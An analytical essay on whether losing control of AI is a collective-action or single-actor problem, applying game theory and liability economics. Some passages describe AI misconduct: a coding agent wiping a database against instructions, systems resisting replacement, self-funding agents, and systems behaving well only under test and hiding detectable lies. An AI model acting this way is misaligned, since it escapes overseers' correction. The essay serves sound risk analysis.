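# Is losing control of AI a collective-action problem or a single-actor problem?

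## What an uncontrolled AI is, and what makes a problem collective

Companies and governments that build advanced AI systems may one day lose the ability to steer or stop one of them. Whether that danger calls for agreements among rival builders depends on whether it is a collective-action problem or a single-actor problem. In a collective-action problem, such as overfishing, each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. In a single-actor problem, whoever takes the risk bears enough of the loss that their own good judgement would be enough to prevent it, as when a farmer smokes in his own hay barn, far from any neighbour.

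Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that careful AI development is a collective-action problem, because competition could push companies to spend less on safety than all of them would like. The best-known example of such a problem is a shared pasture on which every herdsman keeps too many cattle. A herdsman who overgrazes still has his extra cow, but a developer (the company or state that builds an AI system and decides whether to deploy it) keeps nothing if it loses control of its AI, because it can no longer direct the system it hoped to profit from. A developer therefore seems to have enough reason to be careful without any agreement with its rivals. But this reasoning leaves out the harm to everyone else, the pressure of a race, and the chance that every developer's systems go out of control together.

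### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

An uncontrolled AI is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend and that the developer can no longer correct or shut down. Misuse is different because the harmful aim is a person's, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious code. Ordinary malfunction is different because the developer can usually still shut the system down. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding AI that wiped a production database (the live data a business runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. But regaining control of the system was simple.

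Official definitions differ on such cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers any situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the wiped database arguably qualifies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The stricter definition fits the puzzle better, because a developer that can still shut the system down has lost some data and some reputation but still has its product.

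Severity varies considerably even above that bar. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. From these they derived three degrees. "Deviation" does less than roughly $1.4 billion in harm, and people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction; four of the 12 scenarios ended this way. An uncontrolled AI belongs to the bounded or the strict degree. In both, it has escaped its developer, but in a bounded case governments or other firms may still contain it.

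Two kinds of case fit this definition awkwardly. The first is what Stix and colleagues call "pure malfunctions", breakdowns in a system whose aims are fine. They also worry about these, and expect some even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the aims they intend. Such a breakdown involves no unintended aims, so it falls outside the definition, however bad the results. The second is deliberate release. Bengio and colleagues point to existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, and warn that people may choose to release highly autonomous systems. Someone who does so intends the release but cannot control what happens next, so the act falls somewhere between misuse and loss of control.

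*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, if the AI causes enough disruption. A developer could therefore lose everything it built even if the AI achieves nothing for itself. A full loss of control remains a forecast. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems were not capable enough to cause one, but noted that some had already used weak versions of the necessary abilities in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced.

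### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Buyers who hear about bad brakes can choose another make, which reduces the company's sales, but a pedestrian in the car's path had no say in the purchase. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to such outsiders because they bear too little of the cost.

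The same paper adds in a footnote that when a safety failure affects a large part of the population, the company will not treat it as an externality if it also harms the company or its customers, though the company may still give it too little weight. Damage from an uncontrolled AI would probably include both private and shared losses. The private loss would fall on the developer that caused the damage, and that developer would avoid it by holding back. The shared loss would fall on every developer and on bystanders, whoever caused it.

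The tragedy of the commons is a collective-action problem in which each user gains from overusing a shared resource while the harm is spread over everyone. The idea goes back to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". His answer is retold on Econlib, an online economics library. Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, named the problem and put it in numbers. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly +1, because he alone sells it, and bears only a fraction of −1, because all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass.

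In an invented example, ten herdsmen share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 3, which the ten share equally. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.3, so he adds the cow, although the group as a whole loses 2. When all ten have done the same, each has gained 1 and lost 3. In general, with n users, a private gain b and a total damage c, this trap exists whenever b is smaller than c but larger than c/n. It doesn't exist for a sole owner (n = 1), because he bears all the damage himself.

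Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out. Losing control of an AI looks more like pollution than overgrazing. But a factory that pollutes keeps its product, and a herdsman who overgrazes keeps his cow, so in both cases the benefit b survives the damage. A developer that loses control of its AI loses b in exactly the cases where the damage occurs. The developer is therefore taking a gamble in which it gains if it keeps control and loses if it doesn't, and Hardin's calculation does not settle how a sensible developer would bet.

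### Three games

We can distinguish these situations more precisely with game theory. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect; in a race, cooperating means holding back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the standard letters for each party's possible payoffs: R, the reward when both cooperate; T, the temptation of defecting alone; P, the punishment when both defect; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which neither party could do better by changing only its own choice. We can find the equilibria by comparing R with T, which shows a party's better choice if the other cooperates, and S with P, which shows its better choice if the other defects.

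In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In the encyclopedia's simplest example, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give their cap away or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell.

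| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping his cap and 2 by giving it. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. So he keeps his cap either way, and Rose reasons likewise. In the only equilibrium they get 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by both giving.

A stag hunt has the order R > T > P > S. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. If both hunt the stag, each gets 3. If both hunt hares, they compete and get 1 each. If only one hunts hares, he gets 2 because he has no competition, and the one hunting the stag gets 0.

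| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First hunts hares | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects, so there are two equilibria, one good and one poor. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. If the first hunter believes his partner will hunt the stag with probability p, hunting the stag earns him 3p on average and hunting hares earns him 2p + (1 − p). He does better hunting the stag only when p exceeds one half.

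In a harmony game, R is greater than T and S is greater than P, so each side prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. For example, two households in adjoining houses each decide whether to pay 1 to have their own chimney swept. An unswept chimney causes an average of 2 in fire damage to its own household and another 2 to the one next door. A house with no fire damage and no sweeping bill is worth 4.

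| | Second sweeps | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| First sweeps | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First does not | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both households sweep without needing an agreement, even though half the damage from a dirty chimney falls on the neighbours. A large externality does not by itself create a collective-action problem. Now suppose an insurer pays for most of the damage each household suffers from its own chimney, leaving it to bear only 0.5 of the original 2. Sweeping costs 1 and saves the household 0.5, so both stop, and each ends up with 1.5 instead of 3. The insurance has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma without changing the chimneys or the fires.

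The three tables use the same four numbers. Swapping the values of T and R turns the cap game into the stag hunt, and then swapping P and S turns the stag hunt into the chimney game. Bruns (2018), who calls the harmony game "concord", maps such conversions and stresses that different dilemmas pose different challenges for anyone designing rules. Which order of payoffs describes an AI race depends on what winning, losing and losing control are worth to those involved.

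The term "collective-action problem" covers more than the prisoner's dilemma. Older definitions require that each party gain by defecting regardless of what others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each party gain by defecting given what it expects others to do, so their definition includes a stag hunt between hunters who distrust each other. They also observe that such a problem can benefit outsiders, as when a price war hurts all the companies in it but lets their customers pay less.

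### Who bears the loss, and whose decisions cause it

People who call loss of control a single-actor problem may mean that it harms the developer rather than everyone. Or they may mean that one developer's decisions cause it, rather than those of the least careful developer in a field or of many developers together. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum draw two related distinctions in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They separate situations in which individual and collective interests converge from those in which they diverge, and outcomes that depend on one actor from those that depend on several. Four short cases show that knowing who caused a loss of control does not tell you who it harms.

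If a firm's AI wipes the firm's own servers and does no other damage, a single developer both made the decision and bears the loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists losses that a leading AI company and its executives would consider unacceptable, all of them the company's own: intellectual property, adherence to its ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and control over internal infrastructure or code.

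Suppose the same AI instead copies itself to outside machines and brings down power grids on three continents. One developer still made the decision, but everyone bears the loss, including its competitors. By the definition above, this is a single-actor problem only if the developer's own share of the loss was enough to make it careful. If that share was too small, the problem is an externality, which would exist even if the developer had no rivals. Where several developers could each cause such a disaster, the risk is a weakest-link risk, meaning that the least careful developer determines its size.

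In the third case, thousands of developers each hand a small share of decisions, such as purchasing or lending, to AI systems, until people can no longer take those decisions back. Bengio and colleagues include this gradual build-up of economic, cultural and governmental influence among the routes to loss of control, although no single system need meet the definition of an uncontrolled AI. Everyone bears the loss, and withdrawing any one deployment would change almost nothing. This is the closest of the four cases to Hardin's pasture, because here each developer keeps the gain from its own deployment, at least for a while.

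Finally, in a correlated failure, all firms' systems fail at once, perhaps because they share a flawed training method or because one failure sets off the next. If each system harms only its own maker, every developer bears the loss from its own decision, as the firm with the wiped servers did, but if the damage spreads, a developer that held back suffers along with the rest.

### Information, assurance or enforcement

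The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In a harmony game, a developer holds back once it sees the danger correctly, so it needs information, such as better tests, shared research and honest reports of accidents. In a stag hunt, a developer may see the danger clearly and still go ahead because it expects the others to. Mutual assurance helps in that case, meaning that developers have ways to check on one another. Once each trusts the checks, none of them gains by cheating.

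A prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own. Only enforced limits, or penalties large enough to change the payoffs, alter the result. Hardin called his version of this solution "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and it included taxes and parking meters as well as outright bans.

How widely a measure against loss of control must apply depends on whose decisions cause the loss. If a lone developer endangers outsiders, the remedy is liability law or a regulator, and a treaty among rivals would add little. A limit on a weakest-link risk can fail because one developer stays outside it. If the harm comes from many small deployments, a rule that binds only the largest firms may miss most of it.

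## The argument that losing control hurts the developer first

A developer that deploys an AI it may fail to control puts itself at risk. Suppose the developer gains G if control holds and loses L if control fails, and let p be the chance of failure. Deployment has a positive expected gain for the developer only if (1 − p)G exceeds pL, which requires p to be below G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 90, even a developer that cares about nobody else should refuse any risk of failure above 10%.

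Rivals do not appear anywhere in this sum, which is why some people see loss of control as a single-actor problem. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that has escaped its developer's control brings the developer no profit and no power.
2. The developer suffers the damage, perhaps at once.
3. The developer can see this beforehand.
4. So the developer has reason to hold back, whatever other developers do.

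If this argument is right, developers are playing a harmony game, like the two households with the chimneys, and none of them needs a promise from the others.

### Who makes the argument

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson points out that people who lose control of an ordinary organisation lose what they put into it, and may also face liability and retaliation from the rest of the world. They therefore take care, and outsiders can mostly ignore how others run their affairs. Hanson thinks the same should go for AI. According to a comment beneath his post, a party that loses control of its AI "directly loses value, that is not a common pool problem". Hanson makes one exception, for a scenario he calls "foom", in which one small project's AI improves so fast that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together, and neither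 law nor competition can restrain it.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argued that the makers of AI systems and their customers suffer most of the harm when control fails, so both have good reason to monitor and test the systems. He compared the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually leave the rest of the world intact. He would extend liability law to cases where outsiders suffer more than the makers do.

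The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the danger much more seriously. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. But he also explains why we might expect people not to use AI they can't control. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, he writes, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, if nobody could stop house-cleaning robots from killing cats, he would expect the robot industry to struggle rather than many cats to die.

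Carlsmith also cites the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion or so directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Worse failures could physically harm the decision-makers and their families. Everyone who helps create a doomsday virus, for instance, has a strong reason to make sure it never gets out. Carlsmith sees this as an important difference from climate change, where the personal harm to an emitter is usually tiny and comes late. With a severe AI failure, that harm could be "quite high (and in some cases, immediate)". He thanks Ben Garfinkel, another researcher on AI risk, for emphasising such considerations.

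Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) draw a similar contrast with climate change in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They see the risk from an AI race as "more directed towards individual developers or users than collective ones".

Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, makes this argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) with the example of a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes. Engineers could build one, but probably nobody ever has, because nobody wants it. Grace argues that an AI that would do its own creators far more harm than good is at least as useless, so there is no underlying economic pressure to build it, though someone might do so by mistake. She adds that the whole world "coordinates" to eat hardly any sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest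 and people know it.

### Whether an uncontrolled AI earns nothing

A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, argues that developers will build in enough control as a normal part of design because "a completely uncontrollable AI is no good to anyone". This is persuasive for a system that is out of control from its first day, but a system may work well for years before its developer loses control. Carlsmith notes that decision-makers might profit from a system in the short term, or use it to solve social problems, even if it will seek power later.

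Let y be what the system earns before control fails. Deployment is then worthwhile for the developer when p, the risk of losing control, is below G/(G + L − y). With a gain G of 10 and a loss L of 90, early earnings of 5 raise the acceptable risk only from 10% to about 10.5%. If L is just 10, the same earnings raise it from 50% to 67%. If y is larger than L, deployment is worthwhile even if the developer is certain to lose control eventually. Early profit therefore defeats the argument only where the final loss is small or barely affects the people who decide.

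Control can also fail gradually. In *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, Hanson quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagined companies run by profit-maximising AI. Shareholders could capture the value only while they kept effective control of the hardware and the AI's reward signal, and Christiano expected such companies to outgrow the control of both their owners and the police. Hanson answered that governments and courts would have AI of similar ability, so these companies could evade contracts little more easily than firms can today, and people might well trust them to provide a return on investment.

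That answer is reassuring about the owners' money, but it weakens the claim that an out-of-control AI is worthless to them. If the law can make a company pay dividends when its owners can no longer direct it, the owners have less to fear from losing control. In the Quillette essay, Hanson expects that AI systems whose work is hard to follow will use some of their powers to benefit themselves, as human managers do. An owner may tolerate an agent that does this. So the claim can be relied on only for an AI that nobody can correct or shut down and that has stopped being useful.

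### Whether the damage reaches the people who decide

The developer in this calculation is a company or a state, but individual people make the decision. A chief executive who sells her shares in the third year collects y and may never face L. Boeing's losses fell largely on its shareholders, and the prospect of losing $20 billion did not prevent the crashes. Selling shares would not protect an executive from being killed, so Carlsmith's point about bodily harm is stronger than his point about money. But it applies only to the most severe failures, and less to a leader who expects them long after her lifetime.

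The best evidence that carelessness about safety hurts the developer comes from self-driving cars. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, has the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, did worse on safety and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny, but it is not yet clear how much these will hurt the company. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the safety records helped cause the commercial results, and more generally that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense.

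But four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Regulators had turned the danger to other road users into a loss for the company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to one company's product than a crash to a car. They also list steamboats among the industries where firms once raced to the bottom on safety, even though an owner whose boiler exploded would usually lose the boat. They blame such races on companies' ability to push the consequences of poor safety on to others.

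So the premise holds best when the failure is sudden and easy to trace, or bad enough to kill the people who made the decision. How the developer and everyone else share the rest of the damage is a separate question.

### Whether the developer can see it coming

Carlsmith splits a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and how they value the results if it turns out to be safe or unsafe. He assumes that the system will seek power in ways nobody intended, and asks how it could get deployed anyway. Even reckless developers test heavily, and nobody knowingly ships a product that fails to do its job. He therefore worries about systems that do their job very well.

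He asks us to imagine scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keeping them in a laboratory and rewarding them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and plan election campaigns. They don't care about helping people for its own sake, but the rewards are enough to make them cooperate. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be intense. As more people gave them more work, they would come across chances to take power that they never had in the laboratory. The chimpanzees passed every test honestly, so nobody in this story ignores a failed test.

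An AI may also pass its developer's tests by behaving well only while it is being tested. Carlsmith quotes the case of Charles Ofria, a researcher who wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and mutate) could replicate. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped copying themselves there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed. These simple programs did not understand their situation. An AI that does understand its situation, and has aims that deployment would serve, has reason to behave well until its developer releases it.

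There are decent replies to this. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can look inside their own systems and use other AI to help catch deception, and will hand over important decisions only to systems that have proved reliable on lesser ones. In a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, Garfinkel argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and then presumably "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way".

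Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems will probably misbehave first, while people can still correct them. He calls such incidents "warning shots" but doubts they will be enough. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will catch, so incidents could become rarer while the underlying problem stays the same. A developer would then see its accident rate fall and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that its methods were working.

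Experience with human organisations may not help much either. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that we can learn very little from our tolerable success in managing groups of people about how to manage something much more intelligent than any person or organisation. AI developers have no record comparable to the centuries of mutinies and embezzlement that Hanson's founders can learn from.

Overconfidence makes this worse. As Garfinkel fairly summarises Carlsmith's report in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, people may misjudge the risk because they don't appreciate how well a misaligned system could imitate a harmless one. Garfinkel remained more optimistic than Carlsmith overall, but he wrote that the reasons people might knowingly use misaligned systems had changed his views more than anything else in the report.

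The argument's weakest premise is that developers can foresee a loss of control. The replies show that developers can learn a good deal before they deploy. But the argument works only if what they learn is roughly accurate for the most capable systems, which are best able to mislead them.

### Gambling with open eyes

A developer might also see the danger correctly and go ahead anyway. Carlsmith observes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory or scientific discovery, so the fact that a choice knowingly risks death is weak evidence that nobody will make it. He expects people to make such choices when the risk looks small and the prize great. In the earlier sum, death makes L very large, but a large enough G still outweighs it if the risk is small enough.

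L may also be smaller than it looks for some people. Grace mentions a motive for avoiding delay that she has heard in conversation. If advanced AI could make lives very long, a delay that hardly matters to posterity would mean that people alive today die just before it comes. Someone who believes this compares the risk of dying from AI with the near certainty of dying without it. They may be right about their own interests, but their gamble also puts everyone else at risk.

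The usual reply is that large prizes attract people less than is commonly assumed. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but as Grace recounts, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She also points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these could make them more competitive and there is no explicit agreement to hold back. These examples show that people often leave valuable things undone, but they are less reassuring about AI, because companies and states are already spending heavily to pursue it.

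The model built by Han and colleagues shows how a developer could risk everything it has gained and still find the gamble worthwhile. Two developers compete over many rounds for a prize. A careful one pays for safety and moves at normal speed. A careless one moves faster but may suffer a disaster, in which it alone loses all its gains. Suppose careless work is twice as fast and ends in disaster 60% of the time, and the prize is large enough for us to ignore safety costs and interim profits. If the prize averages 100 per round at normal speed, the model gives these payoffs:

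| | Second careful | Second careless |
|---|---|---|
| First careful | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| First careless | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

Two careful developers split the 100. A careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in half the time, which is worth 200 per round, but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it averages 80. Two careless developers average 40 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster falls entirely on the developer that caused it. When carelessness doubles a developer's speed, the paper's formulas imply that it spreads against the developers' common interest if the chance of disaster is between 50% and about 83%. Care wins out only above about 83%.

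A disaster in this model takes away a developer's gains but never leaves it worse off than if it had stayed out. A careful developer that loses the race also gets nothing, so a careless one risks little. If each disaster also causes a loss of 70, through damages, ruin or injury, a 60% risk lowers every careless payoff by 42, so that 80 becomes 38 and 40 becomes −2. Care then has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does (50 against 38, and 0 against −2), and the game is a harmony game again. The argument therefore requires that an uncontrolled AI leave its developer a good deal worse off than losing the race would, not just that it be useless to the developer.

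### Racing, and having reason to race

Developers are moving fast, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, thinks this doesn't prove that speed is in their interest. Many people take it as proof, which Grace thinks confuses what people do with what would benefit them. If chess champions played aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, they would be following a bad strategy, and their play would not make the event a chess tournament.

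Grace's main image is of several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get such a prize. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn what is inside its own by watching other cities pull in theirs. This matters to Grace because people use the race to justify moving fast despite great harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination because rivals will supposedly never stop. Both justifications require that racing benefits the racer, and the fact that everyone is racing doesn't show that it does.

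The image shows that we cannot tell from AI companies' behaviour alone which game they are in. Companies would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race in a harmony game if they had misjudged the danger. The image does not show that the race is foolish, because Grace leaves open what the horses contain, and a city with good reason to expect treasure should open its gates. It also puts each city's soldiers inside that city's own walls, so it assumes that the loss is private.

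### If the developer is only mistaken

Suppose, then, that an uncontrolled AI is worthless to its developer and ruins it, and that the developer lacks only foresight. The developer from the start of this section has 10 to gain and 90 to lose. Suppose the true risk is 30%, but the developer estimates it at 3% from its tests. It expects to gain 7 on average (0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 90), so it deploys, but it actually loses 20 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90). Deploying was a mistake by the developer's own standards, and it would have made the same mistake if it had no rivals.

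This is a problem of mistaken belief, and nobody's interests conflict. The developer would gladly pay for a test that revealed the true figure. A rival who had such a test would lose nothing if the developer stopped, and neither would need to police the other afterwards. Grace uses the case of sand to argue that if AI is that dangerous to whoever builds it, spreading good information could achieve most of what coordination would. She adds that someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

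However, information helps only if it changes what people do. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%, and that the field carried on. She finds that people often accept the argument without letting it affect their behaviour. Similarly, in legend, a priest warned the Trojans about the horse, and they didn't believe him.

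It may also be hard to find a case in which a developer lacks only foresight. As Carlsmith notes, the accuracy of a developer's beliefs depends partly on how much effort it puts into testing, and a company that fears a rival may cut that effort. Competition then causes its mistake, and better information from outside would correct the mistake without removing the pressure behind it. The simplest check is to ask whether the developer would have been just as wrong without a competitor. If so, a single government could require a single developer to undergo a better test, and that developer would be better off even if no rival had to take the same test.

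## How much of the loss falls on the developer

A developer may take far more risk than the rest of the world would accept, even if it judges the danger correctly and would lose everything it has if control failed. Its loss is limited to what it owns, and the harm to other people can be much greater.

The highest risk worth taking is again the break-even point, B/(B + L), where B is the gain if all goes well (G in the previous section) and L is the loss that matters to whoever decides. This break-even point depends heavily on whose gains and losses B and L include.

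Suppose a developer could gain $100 billion or lose $900 billion, which is all it has. Its limit is 100/1,000, or 10%. Suppose losing control would also do $99 trillion of harm to other people, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Adding that harm to L lowers the limit to 0.1%. But this calculation leaves out the benefit other people would get from an AI that worked. If society as a whole gains ten times what the developer gains, the limit is about 1%.

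| What counts | Gain (B) | Loss (L) | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's gain and loss | $100 billion | $900 billion | 10% |
| The developer's gain, everyone's loss | $100 billion | $99.9 trillion | 0.1% |
| Everyone's gain and loss | $1 trillion | $99.9 trillion | about 1% |

If the true risk is 5%, the developer expects to gain $50 billion and goes ahead, while the expected loss to the world as a whole is about $4 trillion. The developer has no rival in this example and has made no mistake, so a better test would not change its decision. If the harm to others were ten times as large, society's limit would fall to about 0.1%, but the developer's would stay at 10%, so it would still go ahead.

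The gap arises because the developer gets a tenth of the gain but bears less than 1% of the loss. If it also bore a tenth of the loss, it would choose the same limit as society. If the harm to others were only $1 trillion, the developer would bear almost half the total loss, and its 10% limit would be stricter than society's limit of about 34%. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer takes too much risk only if the harm to others exceeds $8.1 trillion, nine times its own loss.

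The example assumes a single gamble with two outcomes, a known risk, and a developer that cares only about its average return in money. It also assumes that holding back leaves everyone no better or worse off, which would be false if a rival deployed instead. A developer that especially dreads ruin would accept less risk. So would one that cares about other people, and Askell and colleagues say they treat companies as purely profit-driven only as a kind of worst case. Because the harm to others is so large, even modest concern for them makes a considerable difference. If the people in charge valued a dollar gained or lost by others at one cent of their own, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 10% to about 5.5%. At ten cents, it would fall to about 1.7%, most of the way to society's limit.

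### Harm that nobody can make the developer pay for

The law can shift some of the loss back onto the developer by making it pay damages, but only up to what it owns. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they invested, but the company's victims cannot usually claim the shareholders' houses or savings. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a party that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

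Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs a 5% risk of an accident that would do $100 million of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $2 million. The precaution would prevent $5 million of harm on average, well over its cost. But the company can lose only its $10 million, so the precaution would save it just $0.5 million on average, and it doesn't take it. Shavell found that parties that can't pay for all the harm they might cause also take up dangerous activities too readily and buy too little liability insurance, because full coverage would mean paying premiums for harm they could otherwise leave to their victims.

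Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. If a company can lose no more in a catastrophe than it is able to pay, they expect it to give too little weight to the worst outcomes, and the harm may be too large for an insurer to cover as well. They also point out that a company can be held liable only if the court can still enforce its judgment after the accident. People not yet born cannot sue or switch to a competitor.

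Their other reasons for doubting the usual incentives concern less extreme failures. Buyers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one, and few can judge a complex AI system. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan if a failure may be irreversible. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are too diffuse for a court to attribute to one company. Regulators often know too little to set sensible rules, and a company that dislikes a country's rules can move. A developer that suddenly got far ahead of the rest might be able to seize resources or undermine its competitors, and would then have little need to please customers.

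These weaknesses come partly from law and habit. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not all cut corners on safety, even though they also profit from being first. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make companies in older industries bear more of the losses from their failures. The same pressures could raise an AI developer's share of the loss, up to what it can pay.

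### Putting a price on extinction

The harm in the example is $99 trillion, but it is not obvious what sum would represent the death of everyone. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from the extra pay people demand for slightly more dangerous work. A value of $10 million means that people accept small increases in risk at about that rate. It does not mean that many people would agree to die for $10 million, as Polborn (2025) explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. For eight billion people, the total would be $80 quadrillion, about 800 times the harm in the example. If society stood to gain $1 trillion, the highest acceptable risk would then be about 1 in 80,000. This figure is crude because $10 million is a rich-country value and an AI that worked might be worth far more than $1 trillion.

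Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, did name a limit on the risk that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. In an account Polborn quotes, he said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. By the break-even formula, he was treating the end of the world as about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued.

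Polborn calls the precision of that estimate "pure fantasy". Any given model of the explosion implied either that the atmosphere would burn or that it would not, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. They sometimes had the wrong one, as when an early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated because they had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk might have been 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. A strict limit gives little protection if the estimate can be wrong by that much.

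In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer each year but also carries a 1% annual chance of extinction, and people must choose when to stop using it. Let v be the value of being alive, measured as a multiple of a person's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings an expected loss of 1% of v, so it is worth having as long as v is below 10. Jones starts v at about 6, and it rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and each further gain matters less.

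The total risk depends heavily on how fast v rises. If wellbeing grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a total extinction risk of about 33%. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, at a rate many economists find plausible, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be risking lives to gain years of life rather than money.

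In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. He argues that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI's existential risk could be justified even if we give no weight to future generations.

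Jones's limits are for an average person who receives an average share of the gains. The founder of an AI company would receive far more and, like everyone else, has one life to lose, so the founder's limit should be higher, though not necessarily by much. On the faster-fading assumption, life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale and a life of unlimited wealth only 7, so no fortune would justify a one-off risk of death above one in seven. On the logarithmic assumption, a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk. The risk a selfish founder would accept therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth fades, which economists cannot measure well even for ordinary people.

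### The break-in at Hugging Face

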